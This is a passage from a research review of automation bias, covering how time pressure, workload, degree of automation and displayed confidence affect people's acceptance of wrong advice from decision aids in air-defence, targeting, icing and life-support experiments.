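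Whether a deadline raises or lowers acceptance of advice depends on which part of the decision it shortens. If operators see the label first, they can skip the evidence, and a deadline makes that more attractive. If they must judge the track before they see the label, a rushed judgement may leave them unsure and readier to defer. But if the rush comes after the label appears, they may have no time to reconsider and so keep their first answer, which lowers acceptance. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, cite Cao and colleagues, who found that acceptance rose or fell depending on the task and on when the pressure came.

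In two earlier luggage-screening experiments, the effect of time pressure depended on whether advice came before or after the inspection. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave participants 4.5 or nine seconds to inspect each X-ray, either without an aid or with one of high or low reliability. The shorter limit worsened performance with or without an aid when the advice came first, but it hurt only the people working without an aid when the advice came after the inspection. This suggests that the later advice compensated for the shorter inspection. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

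### When accepting more advice is the better choice

Suppose an operator's full check of a track takes 20 seconds and is right 95% of the time, a hurried check is right 75% of the time, and the aid is right 85% of the time.

| | 20 seconds available | 10 seconds available |
|---|---|---|
| Operator checks and decides alone | 95% correct | 75% correct |
| Operator follows the aid | 85% correct | 85% correct |

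If all mistakes are equally bad, the operator should check when there are 20 seconds available and follow the aid when there are only 10. Combining the aid's label with a hurried check won't work better than simply following the aid, because when the aid and the check disagree, the aid is right about 65% of the time, assuming their errors are independent.

This sensible change of policy would look alarming in an experiment that counted only wrong-advice trials. Out of 1,000 tracks, the aid mislabels 150. Operators who check fully would accept about eight of those labels, while operators who follow the aid would accept all 150, so the deadline would raise wrong acceptance from 5% to 100%. But if the operators had trusted their hurried checks instead, they would have misjudged 250 tracks. The unaided baseline therefore needs the same deadline.

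The example relies on averages, but a real operator knows more than that. Some checks, such as reading a friendly transponder code, take two seconds and are nearly conclusive. An operator who skips such a check because hurried checks are poor on average is making a mistake, however accurate the aid is.

### Drone targets and missile strikes

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice, Keller and colleagues had participants look for targets in a simulated drone task with the help of an aid, and varied the aid's reliability and the time available. Participants with less time depended on the aid more, which improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable. When the aid was unreliable, time pressure made performance worse.

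A related study by Rice and Keller found that people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than it would have done alone. Under time pressure they complied with it, and matched or exceeded its performance. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013), a follow-up that varied how hard the targets were to find, showed that the benefit was smaller for easy targets, presumably because people who can spot a target at a glance need the aid less, even when rushed.

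The result with the unreliable aid is harder to interpret. The participants may have followed its mistakes because they were in a hurry, but they would also have seen less of each image, and that alone would have lowered their scores.

Boussemart and colleagues studied a task closer to command decisions, planning strikes with Tomahawk missiles. They analysed data from 16 participants, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who had to match missiles to missions. Each missile needed the right warhead and navigation equipment for its mission, and a good plan also favoured high-priority missions and missiles likely to hit their targets. Participants could build the plan by hand or ask the computer for one. The computer's plan always met the fixed requirements but usually wasn't the best available.

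Every participant completed two scenarios. In one they had five minutes. The other began the same way, but after three and a half minutes a message from the command centre reversed the mission priorities and left them 90 seconds to make a new plan. The odds of heavier use of the automated planner were twice as high in the interrupted scenario (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). The quality of the plans and the sequences of actions that participants used to build them did not change significantly.

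Boussemart and colleagues attribute the increase to time pressure. They note that participants used the planner about equally in the first three and a half minutes of both scenarios, which rules out a difference in initial difficulty. But the change of orders also gave participants a second plan to make, which might have led them to use the planner more even without time pressure. Participants could also ask for a plan without accepting it, and because the planner never broke a fixed requirement, the experiment had no trials with clearly wrong advice.

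The participants' comments to the experimenters afterwards are more revealing than the averages. Several realised that they should have used the planner after the orders changed but had been under too much pressure to think of it. Others avoided it throughout because they expected to do better by hand. The participant who scored highest under time pressure trusted the algorithm, ran it as soon as the new orders arrived, and used the remaining time to change the assignment of one pair of missiles.

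Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, tested 36 cadets and officers from the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. Participants played drone operators and had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack a group of enemies. An attack was clearly justified in some scenarios and clearly wrong in others. In the rest, it would eliminate enemies but was likely to harm civilians or infrastructure. Participants made decisions both with and without an AI recommendation, which appeared after they had read the scenario.

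The officers attacked in 95.8% of the justified cases, 1.8% of the unjustified ones and 60.3% of the dilemmas. Salatino and colleagues report a significant effect on these rates only from the type of scenario, not from the deadline or the AI. The deadline could still have changed how often officers accepted advice. If hurried officers followed more wrong advice to attack and more wrong advice to hold fire, the two changes could cancel out in the overall attack rate.

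The officers felt slightly less responsible for their decisions under the four-second limit. Their average rating fell from 73.3 to 70.8 on a scale from −100 to 100, and having AI advice lowered it from 75.2 to 69.1. Salatino and colleagues think the deadline's effect supports the idea that time pressure may lead to overreliance. Feeling less responsible could make someone less careful about checking, as Skitka's students suggested, but these ratings don't show that the officers checked less.

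### AI advice under a deadline

Swaroop and colleagues tested the timing of advice with a more demanding task. Participants played doctors who chose medicines for sick aliens by working through a set of logical rules. An AI recommendation with a short explanation appeared either before they answered or after their first answer. Two countdown timers created the time pressure, one for the session and one that pushed participants to finish each puzzle.

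In the larger of the two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes either with or without time pressure. Those under pressure followed wrong advice more often and answered faster when the recommendation came first than in the other conditions. People without time pressure showed no such difference. Copying a recommendation saves nearly all the work of solving a logic puzzle, but someone who has already answered can save little time by copying.

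Their other experiment, with 159 people, switched the timers on and off between five-minute blocks. Introducing the timers changed how people behaved, but removing them did little to reverse the change. Many experiments on time pressure, including those by Rieger and Manzey, Boussemart and colleagues, and Hua and colleagues, test the same people with and without it. If habits formed under time pressure persist, such experiments will underestimate its effect.

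Hua and colleagues had 129 people judge 78 pairs of faces. Participants gave a first answer, saw the decision of a simulated face-recognition system, and then gave a final answer. They knew the system was correct 92.3% of the time. The first two columns in the table come from the averages Hua and colleagues report.

| Time faces were visible | First answers correct | Final answers correct | Trials on which people changed their answer |
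|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

People changed their answers significantly more often after a two-second view than after a ten-second one, and the system helped them more. But they also made more mistakes in their first answers, so they disagreed with the system more often. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that they accepted the system's answer in about 50% of disagreements after two seconds and 46% after ten. Much of the extra switching therefore came from disagreeing more often, and only part from deferring more readily. They would have done even better if they had always deferred, since the system was far more accurate than they were at any viewing time.

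The system made two mistakes in each condition. Seeing them reduced accuracy on those pairs by 44% after two seconds, 45% after five and 31% after ten, relative to people's first answers. The relative figures are useful because only someone who was right at first can be misled, and they suggest that people accept more wrong advice when they have less time. The increase was not significant (p = 0.29), but with only 258 such trials in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real one. An earlier experiment by the same group also found the expected pattern without reaching significance, possibly because its faces were too easy.

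In the pathology experiment described earlier, the experts had a time limit for half of their tumour-cell estimates. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) report in *Stuck on Suggestions* that the experts abandoned correct assessments for wrong AI advice no more often under the limit than without it, but when they did, their estimates were further from the truth under the limit. The AI improved accuracy overall and offset some of the harm that time pressure did when the experts worked alone.

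There were only 38 harmful changes to divide between the two conditions, so a moderate increase in their number could have gone unnoticed. The growing size of the errors fits a second result, that the experts' estimates moved closer to the AI's under the limit. Researchers often measure this as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

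*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which appears to analyse the same experiment, reports an average reliance on the AI of 0.49 without a time limit and 0.55 with one, with 280 estimates in each condition. Reliance is measured from 0 to 1, so an expert who first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% scores 0.5.

This difference is small, and deference to the AI may not explain all of it. The experts made their first estimates two weeks before the aided ones. Someone who judged the same image differently the second time might land nearer the AI's figure by chance, and people are probably less consistent when rushed. Rosbach and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate the separate influences of the AI and the expert's earlier judgement. The AI's influence grew under the time limit, but the expert's earlier judgement still had slightly more influence.

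### When a deadline makes no difference

Rieger and colleagues also used their five- and ten-second luggage task to test whether hurried people depend more on an aid, and found no sign that they do. The aid was correct 85% of the time, with eight false alarms and one miss in every 60 images. People were right on 88.3% of images without it and 86.3% with it. The deadline lowered performance by a similar amount with and without the aid.

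Rieger and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found more dependence on the aid because they used much tighter time limits, which may have left people with no alternative. Their own participants also had little to gain from the aid, since those given ten seconds were clearly more accurate than it was and those given five were about as accurate. By the reasoning in the invented example, they had no good reason to start following it, and it is mildly reassuring that they didn't.

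Stress can accompany a deadline, but the two may have different effects. McGuire and Bernkopf (2023), in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*, studied stress without a time limit in 80 people at the US Naval Postgraduate School, 75 of them on active duty. Half went through a standard procedure that combines a lack of control with the fear of being judged, and the other half went through a milder version for comparison. Anxiety scores and levels of the stress hormone cortisol confirmed that the standard procedure caused stress.

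Participants then predicted the next number in a sequence, saw the choice of an AI partner and gave a final answer. One partner was correct 90% of the time and the other 60%, though participants had been told that both were about 90% accurate. They deferred more often to the better partner. Stress had no significant overall effect on how often they deferred to either partner. Among men who hadn't been told about the payment for correct answers, stress reduced reliance on the better partner. This is the reverse of what McGuire and Bernkopf predicted, but it comes from a small subgroup and needs replication.

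Raising the stakes without shortening the time doesn't seem to make people more discerning, either. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake took longer to decide, but they were not significantly better at resisting wrong AI advice and, if anything, were worse. So people who slow down under pressure may not be using the extra time to check the aid.

### Wrong advice or advice in general

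A deadline could make people accept more wrong advice in two ways. They might accept all advice more readily, which can improve performance if the aid is good enough. Or they might become worse at telling good advice from bad, in which case they would also reject more good advice.

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) uses two measures that can separate these possibilities: how often people who start with a wrong answer switch to correct advice, and how often people who start with the right answer keep it when the advice is wrong. Both were lower under time pressure, and accuracy fell slightly. The paper concludes that stressed participants relied more on the AI, but a general increase in reliance should have made them switch to correct advice more often. It looks more like they became worse at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

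An experiment on managing uncrewed vehicles suggests the same. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft had participants accept or reject automated advice about which vehicle to send on a mission. Participants made less accurate decisions with 12 seconds than with 25, and Salatino and colleagues report that participants with less time also detected fewer of the aid's errors. Making the aid's reasoning more visible improved decisions but didn't remove the effect of time pressure, as one would expect if people need time to use the extra information.

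The face-matching results and the drone study with Rice and Keller's reliable aid fit better with a general increase in acceptance, because people in a hurry accepted more good advice and performed better as a result. In both cases, the aid gave advice on a judgment that people found difficult, and people in a hurry had little independent evidence to check the advice against. In the vehicle task, people had information they could use to evaluate the advice if they had time to work through it. This difference between the tasks may explain the results, though no experiment here has tested that directly.

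Time pressure therefore appears, under some conditions, to make people accept advice more often in general, including wrong advice. None of these experiments shows that it makes people favour wrong advice in particular. For a threat-assessment crew, the greater danger is probably that decisive evidence against the label is on the screen but takes a few seconds longer to read than the crew has.

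## Workload and how much of the task the aid takes over

Operators often run short of time because they have several jobs to do at once. Giving the aid more of the task usually reduces their workload, but experiments have produced conflicting results on whether it also makes people more likely to follow the aid when it is wrong. Much of the conflict arises because the aids took over different parts of the task.

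### Stages and degrees of automation

Most of these experiments use a model that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed in 2000. It divides a task into four stages, any of which an aid can support or take over.

| Stage | Example in air defence | What the operator still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Highlights a fast, descending aircraft | Identify it and choose a response |
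| Analysing information | Labels the aircraft "hostile" | Choose a response |
| Selecting an action | Recommends engaging it with a particular battery | Accept or reject the recommendation |
| Carrying out the action | Fires once the operator confirms | Confirm and supervise |

Aids also differ within a stage. One might rank every possible response, while another gives only the best one. Researchers say an aid has a higher "degree of automation" if it covers later stages or does more within the same stage. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, cite THAAD, a US Army system for intercepting ballistic missiles. It automates much of the first three stages but leaves a person in control of carrying out the action.

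An operator whose aid only highlights tracks will discover many of its false alarms, because the operator still has to identify each highlighted track. If the aid also labels a track "hostile", identifying it independently becomes an extra step that a busy operator can skip. A recommendation to engage is even harder to check because it depends on several judgements, such as whether the track is hostile, whether it is in range, and whether a friendly aircraft is in the way.

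Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo add that people who receive recommendations may stop working out the value of each option for themselves or considering options the aid left out. When the aid fails, they have no assessment of their own to compare with its advice. Designers can display the raw data beside the recommendation, but this helps only if the operator takes the time to interpret the data.

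### Simulated targeting

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman tested this in a 2007 experiment that Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe. Participants saw a battlefield map with enemy units, friendly units and a headquarters. They had to identify the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to attack it. One version of the aid listed possible pairings with relevant distances but recommended none. The other three ranked all the pairings, offered the best three, or gave only the best one. The aid was correct either 80% or 60% of the time.

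When the aid was right, it made participants more accurate. Recommendations helped more than the plain list, and the single best choice helped most. Recommendations also made decisions significantly faster. When the aid was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three forms of recommendation, but not with the plain list.

The drop was larger with the 80% aid than with the 60% aid. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo call this a paradox of decision automation, in which a better aid makes over-reliance more likely. As with the steady aid described earlier, though, a more accurate aid is wrong less often, so people may still follow fewer wrong recommendations in total.

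The paper concludes that designers can automate information gathering and analysis heavily but should keep decision automation at a moderate level unless it is perfectly reliable. The results support caution about recommendations, but they don't show that a moderate level is safe. Accuracy fell even when the aid only ranked all the options, the lowest degree of decision automation in the experiment. A display that sorts tracks by threat level could mislead operators in the same way, even though it may appear only to organise information.

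The comparison with the plain list also has a weakness. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo do not say what errors the list contained, and a wrong distance in one row could be much less misleading than a wrong recommendation.

In 1990, Crocoll and Coury found a similar difference in a task closer to air defence. Their participants identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them, with an imperfect aid that gave either status information about the aircraft or a recommended identification. According to Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, wrong advice did more harm when it came as a recommendation. Participants had no other task, so competition for their attention can't explain the result.

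### The size of the cost

A later experiment with the targeting task better shows how much wrong recommendations harm performance. In *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012) gave 100 people ten seconds for each decision. Only artillery could attack, the enemy had to be within 20 km, and the closest pairing took priority, with ties broken by distance from headquarters. The aid recommended one pairing, and participants could press a button to see the distances for the recommended units.

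The researchers selected two groups of 50 by their variants of a gene that affects the balance of dopamine and norepinephrine, two chemical messengers in the brain. The first three rows of the table give the published averages. The last row is a rough estimate that assumes people did as well when the 80% aid was correct as they did with an aid that was always correct.

| | Low enzyme activity | High enzyme activity |
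|---|---|---|
| No aid | 83.9% correct | 82.5% correct |
| Aid always correct | 94.0% correct | 93.6% correct |
| Aid correct 80% of the time | 89.9% correct | 87.6% correct |
| Wrong-advice trials only (estimate) | about 74% correct | about 64% correct |

On this estimate, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points in one group and about 19 in the other, compared with working alone. Each point of error in the assumption would change these figures by four points. Both groups still did better overall with the 80% aid than without it, even though the aid was slightly less accurate than they were by themselves.

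Practice may explain some of that improvement, because everyone completed the 50 unaided trials first. Everyone also saw 50 correct recommendations in a row before the aid began to make mistakes, which may have encouraged them to follow it.

The low-activity group checked recommendations more often and was significantly more accurate on wrong-advice trials. This suggests that checking helped, although people who check more may also differ in other ways. The link to the gene needs more caution, since many associations between single genes and behaviour have failed to replicate. The check button displayed distances only for the recommended pairing, so participants still had to look at the map to see whether another pairing was better.

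### How other tasks compete with checking

People with several tasks tend to shift attention away from whatever the aid is handling. In the 1993 flight simulation described earlier, for example, participants overlooked more failures with the constant system only when they had other tasks.

Suppose an air-defence operator has two minutes to check four tracks, at 20 seconds each, and make 40 seconds of radio reports. This work fills the time exactly. Two more tracks would bring it to 160 seconds, so the operator would have to skip something. Someone will notice a missing radio report almost immediately, but nobody will notice a skipped check unless the aid's label was wrong. The operator therefore has a reason to skip the check even if the two jobs are equally important.

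This also limits how much work an aid can save. Operators who repeat everything the aid has done save very little time. Checking a proposed answer is often quicker than finding one from scratch, so an aid can save time without making operators less careful, but further savings have to come from checking less.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo cite Cummings and Guerlain's 2007 Tomahawk missile study as an example of supervision so demanding that operators will need automated support. The related strike-planning experiment by Boussemart and colleagues shows when people choose to hand over work, but it doesn't compare the effects of wrong advice from aids with different degrees of automation.

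One proposed solution is adaptive automation, in which the aid takes over more or less of the task as conditions change. The trigger could be an event in the mission, a drop in the operator's performance or a physiological sign of overload. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report that in simulations with several uncrewed vehicles, adaptive automation improved performance and situation awareness and made workload more balanced. They also cite Billings and Woods, who warned in 1994 that it could make a system less predictable. Adaptive automation also poses a risk of automation bias, because the aid would take over most of the task when the operator has the least time to check it.

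### Routine benefit and failure cost

catlab's *Effects of individual differences in working memory on performance and trust* (2016), from a research group at Clemson University, summarises earlier studies as finding that correct automation helps and incorrect automation hurts, particularly at higher degrees of automation. The main statistical support for a trade-off of this kind comes from a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, who pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

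Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the aids within each experiment, once by degree of automation and once by how well people performed with them. They treated differences that weren't statistically significant as ties. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to +1, where +1 means that performance improved with every increase in the degree of automation.

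| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the aid worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the aid broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

Higher degrees of automation tended to improve routine performance and reduce workload, but people did worse when they had to take over. Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall further. The correlations measure how consistent the pattern was, but not how much performance changed.

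The trade-off looked much stronger in six experiments that compared aids that analyse information with aids that select an action. The average correlations were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. But only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from Manzey's research group in Berlin. That is too little evidence to establish the step from analysis to action selection as a danger point.

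A breakdown also differs from wrong advice. In the experiments behind the −0.34, the aid stopped working and people had to do its job by hand, which tests whether they have kept their skills and know what is going on. An air-defence operator who accepts a wrong "hostile" label has no such warning that the aid has failed. The meta-analysis included commission errors but counted them under situation awareness, together with omission errors and questionnaire answers. Of the 11 experiments with data on awareness, four found no effect of the degree of automation and two found that awareness improved. One of the four, Cummings and Mitchell's experiment on supervising several drones, also found no effect on routine performance.

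### An experiment in which the degree made no difference

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) measured wrong-advice errors separately from performance after a breakdown. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise a space capsule's simulated life-support system. When a fault occurred, the students had to diagnose it, order the right repair and keep the system stable during the one-minute repair. They also had to record carbon dioxide levels every minute and respond quickly whenever a communication icon appeared.

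The students worked in four groups of 14. One group had no aid. The second had an aid that diagnosed the fault, the third had one that also listed the actions to take, and the fourth had one that carried out those actions once the student confirmed them. Every student could check a diagnosis by opening readings from tanks, valves and sensors. The researchers told those with an aid that it was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check its diagnoses.

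The aid correctly diagnosed 18 faults over two hours, then misdiagnosed a 19th. Six of the 14 students whose aid only gave diagnoses followed the wrong one (43%), as did seven of the 14 whose aid also listed actions to take (50%) and five of the 14 whose aid carried the actions out (36%). One of the 14 unaided students misdiagnosed the same fault (7%). Having an aid therefore raised the error rate on that fault by about 36 percentage points on average, and the differences between the aids were not significant.

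The students with an aid still did better overall. They correctly diagnosed nearly all of the other 18 faults and about 98% of all 19, compared with 91% for the unaided group in both cases.

Students with the most automated aid checked its diagnoses less carefully. They ordered the correct repair after 20.9 seconds on average, compared with about 28 seconds in the other two aided groups, even though all three aids gave the same diagnosis. For the most complicated faults, a full check required adjusting the system and watching what happened, and many students in this group skipped that step. The group also lost some of the benefit of practice at stabilising the system by hand, which showed when the researchers later removed the aid.

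Incomplete checking explains only some of the errors, however. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened all the readings needed to detect the error. Students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who missed it went through the readings at their usual speed. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch suggest that many of these students looked at the contradicting evidence without taking it in. The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since people who notice a contradiction will slow down to investigate. The researchers' second experiment tested the explanation more directly.

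### Why the experiments disagree

The simplest explanation is that every aid in the Berlin experiment gave the same wrong diagnosis, and the more automated versions only added actions that followed from it. Rovira and colleagues compared recommendations with a list that gave no conclusion, and Crocoll and Coury compared a recommended identification with status information. A recommended identification would count as a diagnosis on the Berlin group's scale, and even their least automated aid provided one. The three experiments are therefore compatible if most of the harm comes from the aid stating a conclusion, and adding a recommended action makes little further difference.

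A 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder is evidence against that explanation. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch report that pilots dealt with ice on their aircraft using an aid that identified whether the ice was on the wing or the tail. Another version of the aid also recommended what to do. Wrong information from either version made pilots perform worse than with no aid, and the harm was greater when the aid recommended an action. The pilots could feel from the aircraft's movement that the advice was wrong, but many followed it anyway. So a recommended action may add to the harm of a wrong conclusion, at least when the person has to respond quickly.

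The Berlin experiment could easily have missed a difference like this. It had 14 people in each group and one wrong diagnosis per person, so even a true difference of 20 or 30 percentage points between the aids would probably not have been statistically significant. In two earlier experiments with a similar life-support task and aid, 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in one and 75% in the other, so these rates can vary widely.

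How much people check an aid's advice also depends on whether accepting it saves time. Lorenz and colleagues used essentially the same life-support task in 2002, but their most automated aid acted by itself after a fixed interval unless the operator vetoed it. People with that aid spent more time checking its diagnoses than people with a less automated one. Agreeing early gained them nothing, whereas in the Berlin experiment a quick confirmation started the repair sooner and let the aid take over the manual work. The comparison suggests that a high degree of automation reduces checking partly because confirming quickly saves people time and work. An automatic countdown would still be dangerous in a weapon system for other reasons.

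Aids that only provide information can also cause harm. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found that controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with reliable automation than without it. Their performance fell significantly when the automation was imperfect, with a marginal trend towards worse performance when it missed conflicts than when it gave false alarms. An operator given a list of every option still has to compare them, but an aid that announces only some conflicts can draw the operator's attention away from the rest.

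As with time pressure, it matters whether a higher degree of automation makes people readier to accept any advice or worse at telling good advice from bad. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025) uses a simulation in which people accept or reject a recommended plan. Its scoring can separate the two effects because d′ measures how well people distinguish correct recommendations from wrong ones, and c measures their general tendency to agree.

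Suppose people accept 95% of correct recommendations and 30% of wrong ones from a simple aid, then 98% and 46% from a more automated one. They follow many more wrong recommendations from the second aid only because they are more willing to agree. Their ability to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones is about the same, with a d′ of about 2.2 in both cases. The targeting results, with larger gains when the aid was right and larger losses when it was wrong, look more like this greater willingness to agree than a loss of discernment. The students who read the contradicting data at their usual speed and still followed the wrong diagnosis seem more likely to have had trouble telling good advice from bad.

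Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that researchers can use experiments like these to predict performance in complex workplaces. Replying to Kaber, who was concerned about the inconsistent results, they argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that researchers should develop design principles by observing complex systems. Their argument is a good reason not to choose the degree of automation for an air-defence system from an average correlation. It is a weaker objection to the finding that competent people follow an aid's wrong conclusions even when they could have checked them, which appears in targeting, aircraft icing and life-support tasks. If most of the harm comes from the aid stating a conclusion, removing the "engage" recommendation from an air-defence display would help only a little as long as the display still labels the track "hostile".

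## Stated confidence, displayed evidence and explanations

Designers who keep a label such as "hostile" on the display can add information beside it to help operators judge how much to trust it. Researchers have tested four kinds of added information.

| Information | Example from air defence |
|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 80% of the tracks this aid labels hostile are hostile |
| Confidence in this case | This track is 60% likely to be hostile |
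| Evidence for and against | The track is descending towards the ship, but it is on a civil air route |
| A reason the aid may err | The aid can confuse two aircraft that fly close together |

An aid's confidence in each label can help the operator choose which labels to check. Its overall reliability can't, because that figure is the same for every track. Suppose an aid labels 1,000 tracks and gets 850 right. It displays 95% confidence on 600 of them and 70% on the other 400. If those figures are accurate, 120 of the 150 errors are among the 400 low-confidence tracks, and an operator with time for 400 checks should check those. The other 30 errors are among the 600 high-confidence tracks, which the operator has good reason to leave unchecked.

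### Combining confidence with one's own evidence

Operators often have an opinion about a track before they see the aid's. The correct way to combine the two is to multiply the operator's odds that the track is hostile by the likelihood ratio of the aid's evidence, which is how many times more likely that evidence is if the track is hostile than if it isn't. An alert changes the base-rate odds of a threat in the same way. An operator who thinks a track is 30% likely to be hostile has odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. If the aid adds independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of four, the odds rise to 1.71, a probability of 63%.

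Aids more often display a probability than a likelihood ratio, and that probability already includes the base rate. So does the operator's own estimate. Combining them therefore means taking the base rate out once:

combined odds = operator's odds × aid's odds ÷ base-rate odds

If 20% of tracks are hostile, the operator's own evidence points to 30%, and the aid displays 50%, most people would probably settle on about 40%. The right answer is again 63%, because the combined odds are 0.43 × 1 ÷ 0.25, or 1.71. This is higher than either estimate because each source independently makes the track look more suspicious than average. Operators won't do this calculation while an aircraft approaches, and with a 50% threshold the intuitive answer would lead them to the opposite decision.

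The calculation also assumes that the aid's confidence is calibrated, meaning it matches how often the aid is right. If an aid displays 80% where half of all tracks are hostile, the implied likelihood ratio is four. But if only 60% of the tracks given that figure are hostile, the true ratio is 1.5, and the operator should move from 30% to 39%. An operator who trusted the displayed figure would move to 63%.

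A calibrated aid can mislead in the same way if it uses evidence the operator has already counted. Suppose an operator thinks there is about a 10% chance that an aircraft is hostile, then sees it descend steeply, which is four times as likely if the aircraft is hostile as if it is not. The operator raises the estimate to about 30%. If the aid then labels the track hostile because of the same descent, the label adds no new information, and an operator who treats it as separate evidence will count the descent twice.

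| The aid's evidence | True likelihood ratio | Where an operator at 30% should end up |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and calibrated | 4 | 63% |
| Independent but overconfident | 1.5 | 39% |
| The same as the operator's | 1 | 30% |

Real aids and operators usually rely on some of the same evidence, so the right answer will often lie between 30% and 63%. An operator who sees only a confidence figure cannot tell where in that range it falls, which is one argument for displaying the evidence too.

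A display's stated confidence can also become miscalibrated when threats become rarer and nobody adjusts the display. If evidence justifies 80% confidence that a track is hostile when half of all tracks are, the same evidence justifies only 17% confidence when 5% of tracks are hostile.

A single percentage can also hide different problems. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022), from a Johns Hopkins laboratory, lists four: the evidence may be imprecise, it may belong to a different object, the sources may conflict, or the system may have no category for the object. A display of 50% could mean that two good sensors disagree or that no sensor has produced anything useful. The operator should investigate the disagreement in the first case and look for new information in the second.

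### Reliability figures in combat identification

Some identification systems for infantry use a device on the rifle that sends a signal to a transponder on the target's helmet. If the transponder replies, the device reports a friend. If it doesn't, the device reports "unknown", and the target may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed. To decide what to do about an "unknown" target, soldiers need to know how many such targets are enemies.

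Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, tested whether it helps to give people that figure. Their 24 participants used two versions of a simulated device. The share of "unknown" targets that were enemies was 67% with one version and 80% with the other. Rein and colleagues list the same two aids as 75% and 88% correct overall, which is higher because the overall figures include the friends that the device identified. The researchers told half of the participants how reliable each version was.

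People should be readier to fire on an "unknown" target when a larger share of unknown targets are enemies. Participants who knew the figures adjusted their readiness to fire more appropriately than those who had to learn from experience. But the figures did not work simply by changing what people believed. Participants who thought the aid was more reliable trusted it more, and those who trusted it more relied on it more, yet belief and reliance were not significantly correlated. With 24 participants, this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, but it is a reason to measure what soldiers do after a briefing as well as whether they remember the number.

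Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011), in *Beyond Identity*, put the reliability figure on the device's display instead. The four designs they compared showed reliability as either a pie chart or a random mesh of coloured dots, and either combined it with the target's identity or kept it separate. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined the two, plausibly because a hurried person can skip a separate reliability gauge. They also told targets apart better with the mesh than with the pie chart, but in a second experiment, which used brief views of still scenes, this was true only when reliability was lower.

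### Confidence that changes from case to case

The best-known test of case-by-case confidence used an aid for pilots whose aircraft were collecting ice. In an earlier experiment, Sarter and Schroeder found that pilots did worse with wrong information from such an aid than with no aid, especially when the icing condition was unfamiliar (*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*).

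McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave a decision aid for in-flight icing to two groups of 15 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Both groups knew the aid's overall reliability, and one also had a continually updated display of its current confidence. Pilots with this display had significantly fewer stalls from icing and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response wasn't working.

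The pilots were experienced professionals doing a task close to their own job, which makes the result more persuasive than most in this field. However, the reversals limit how far it applies to weapons. A pilot who responds to the wrong kind of ice can feel that the aircraft isn't recovering and try something else, which an air-defence operator can't do after firing a missile at an airliner. If much of the benefit came from pilots who corrected themselves in time, a confidence display would help less with irreversible decisions. Because both groups had the aid, the experiment can't show whether either did better than pilots without one.

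Price (2012), in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, found no benefit from confidence displays in a very different task, choosing between prescription drug plans with the help of a decision aid. Price compared several ways of showing the aid's confidence, including facial expressions, with no confidence display. None made a difference to trust or to the quality of participants' decisions. Price raises the possibility that participants, who got feedback after every decision, judged the aid by its record and ignored its confidence.

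Price recommends that designers test any confidence display against a group without one, and complains that earlier studies did not. The recommendation is sound, but the complaint seems unfair to McGuirl and Sarter, whose comparison group had only the overall figure. Price also distinguishes tasks in which people lack information from tasks in which they lack the mental capacity to use the information they have. Choosing between many drug plans with many features is the second kind, and an extra number adds to the work. An operator with six tracks to assess may be in the same position, in which case a confidence figure would help only if it let the operator skip something else.

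### Confident predictions and human effort

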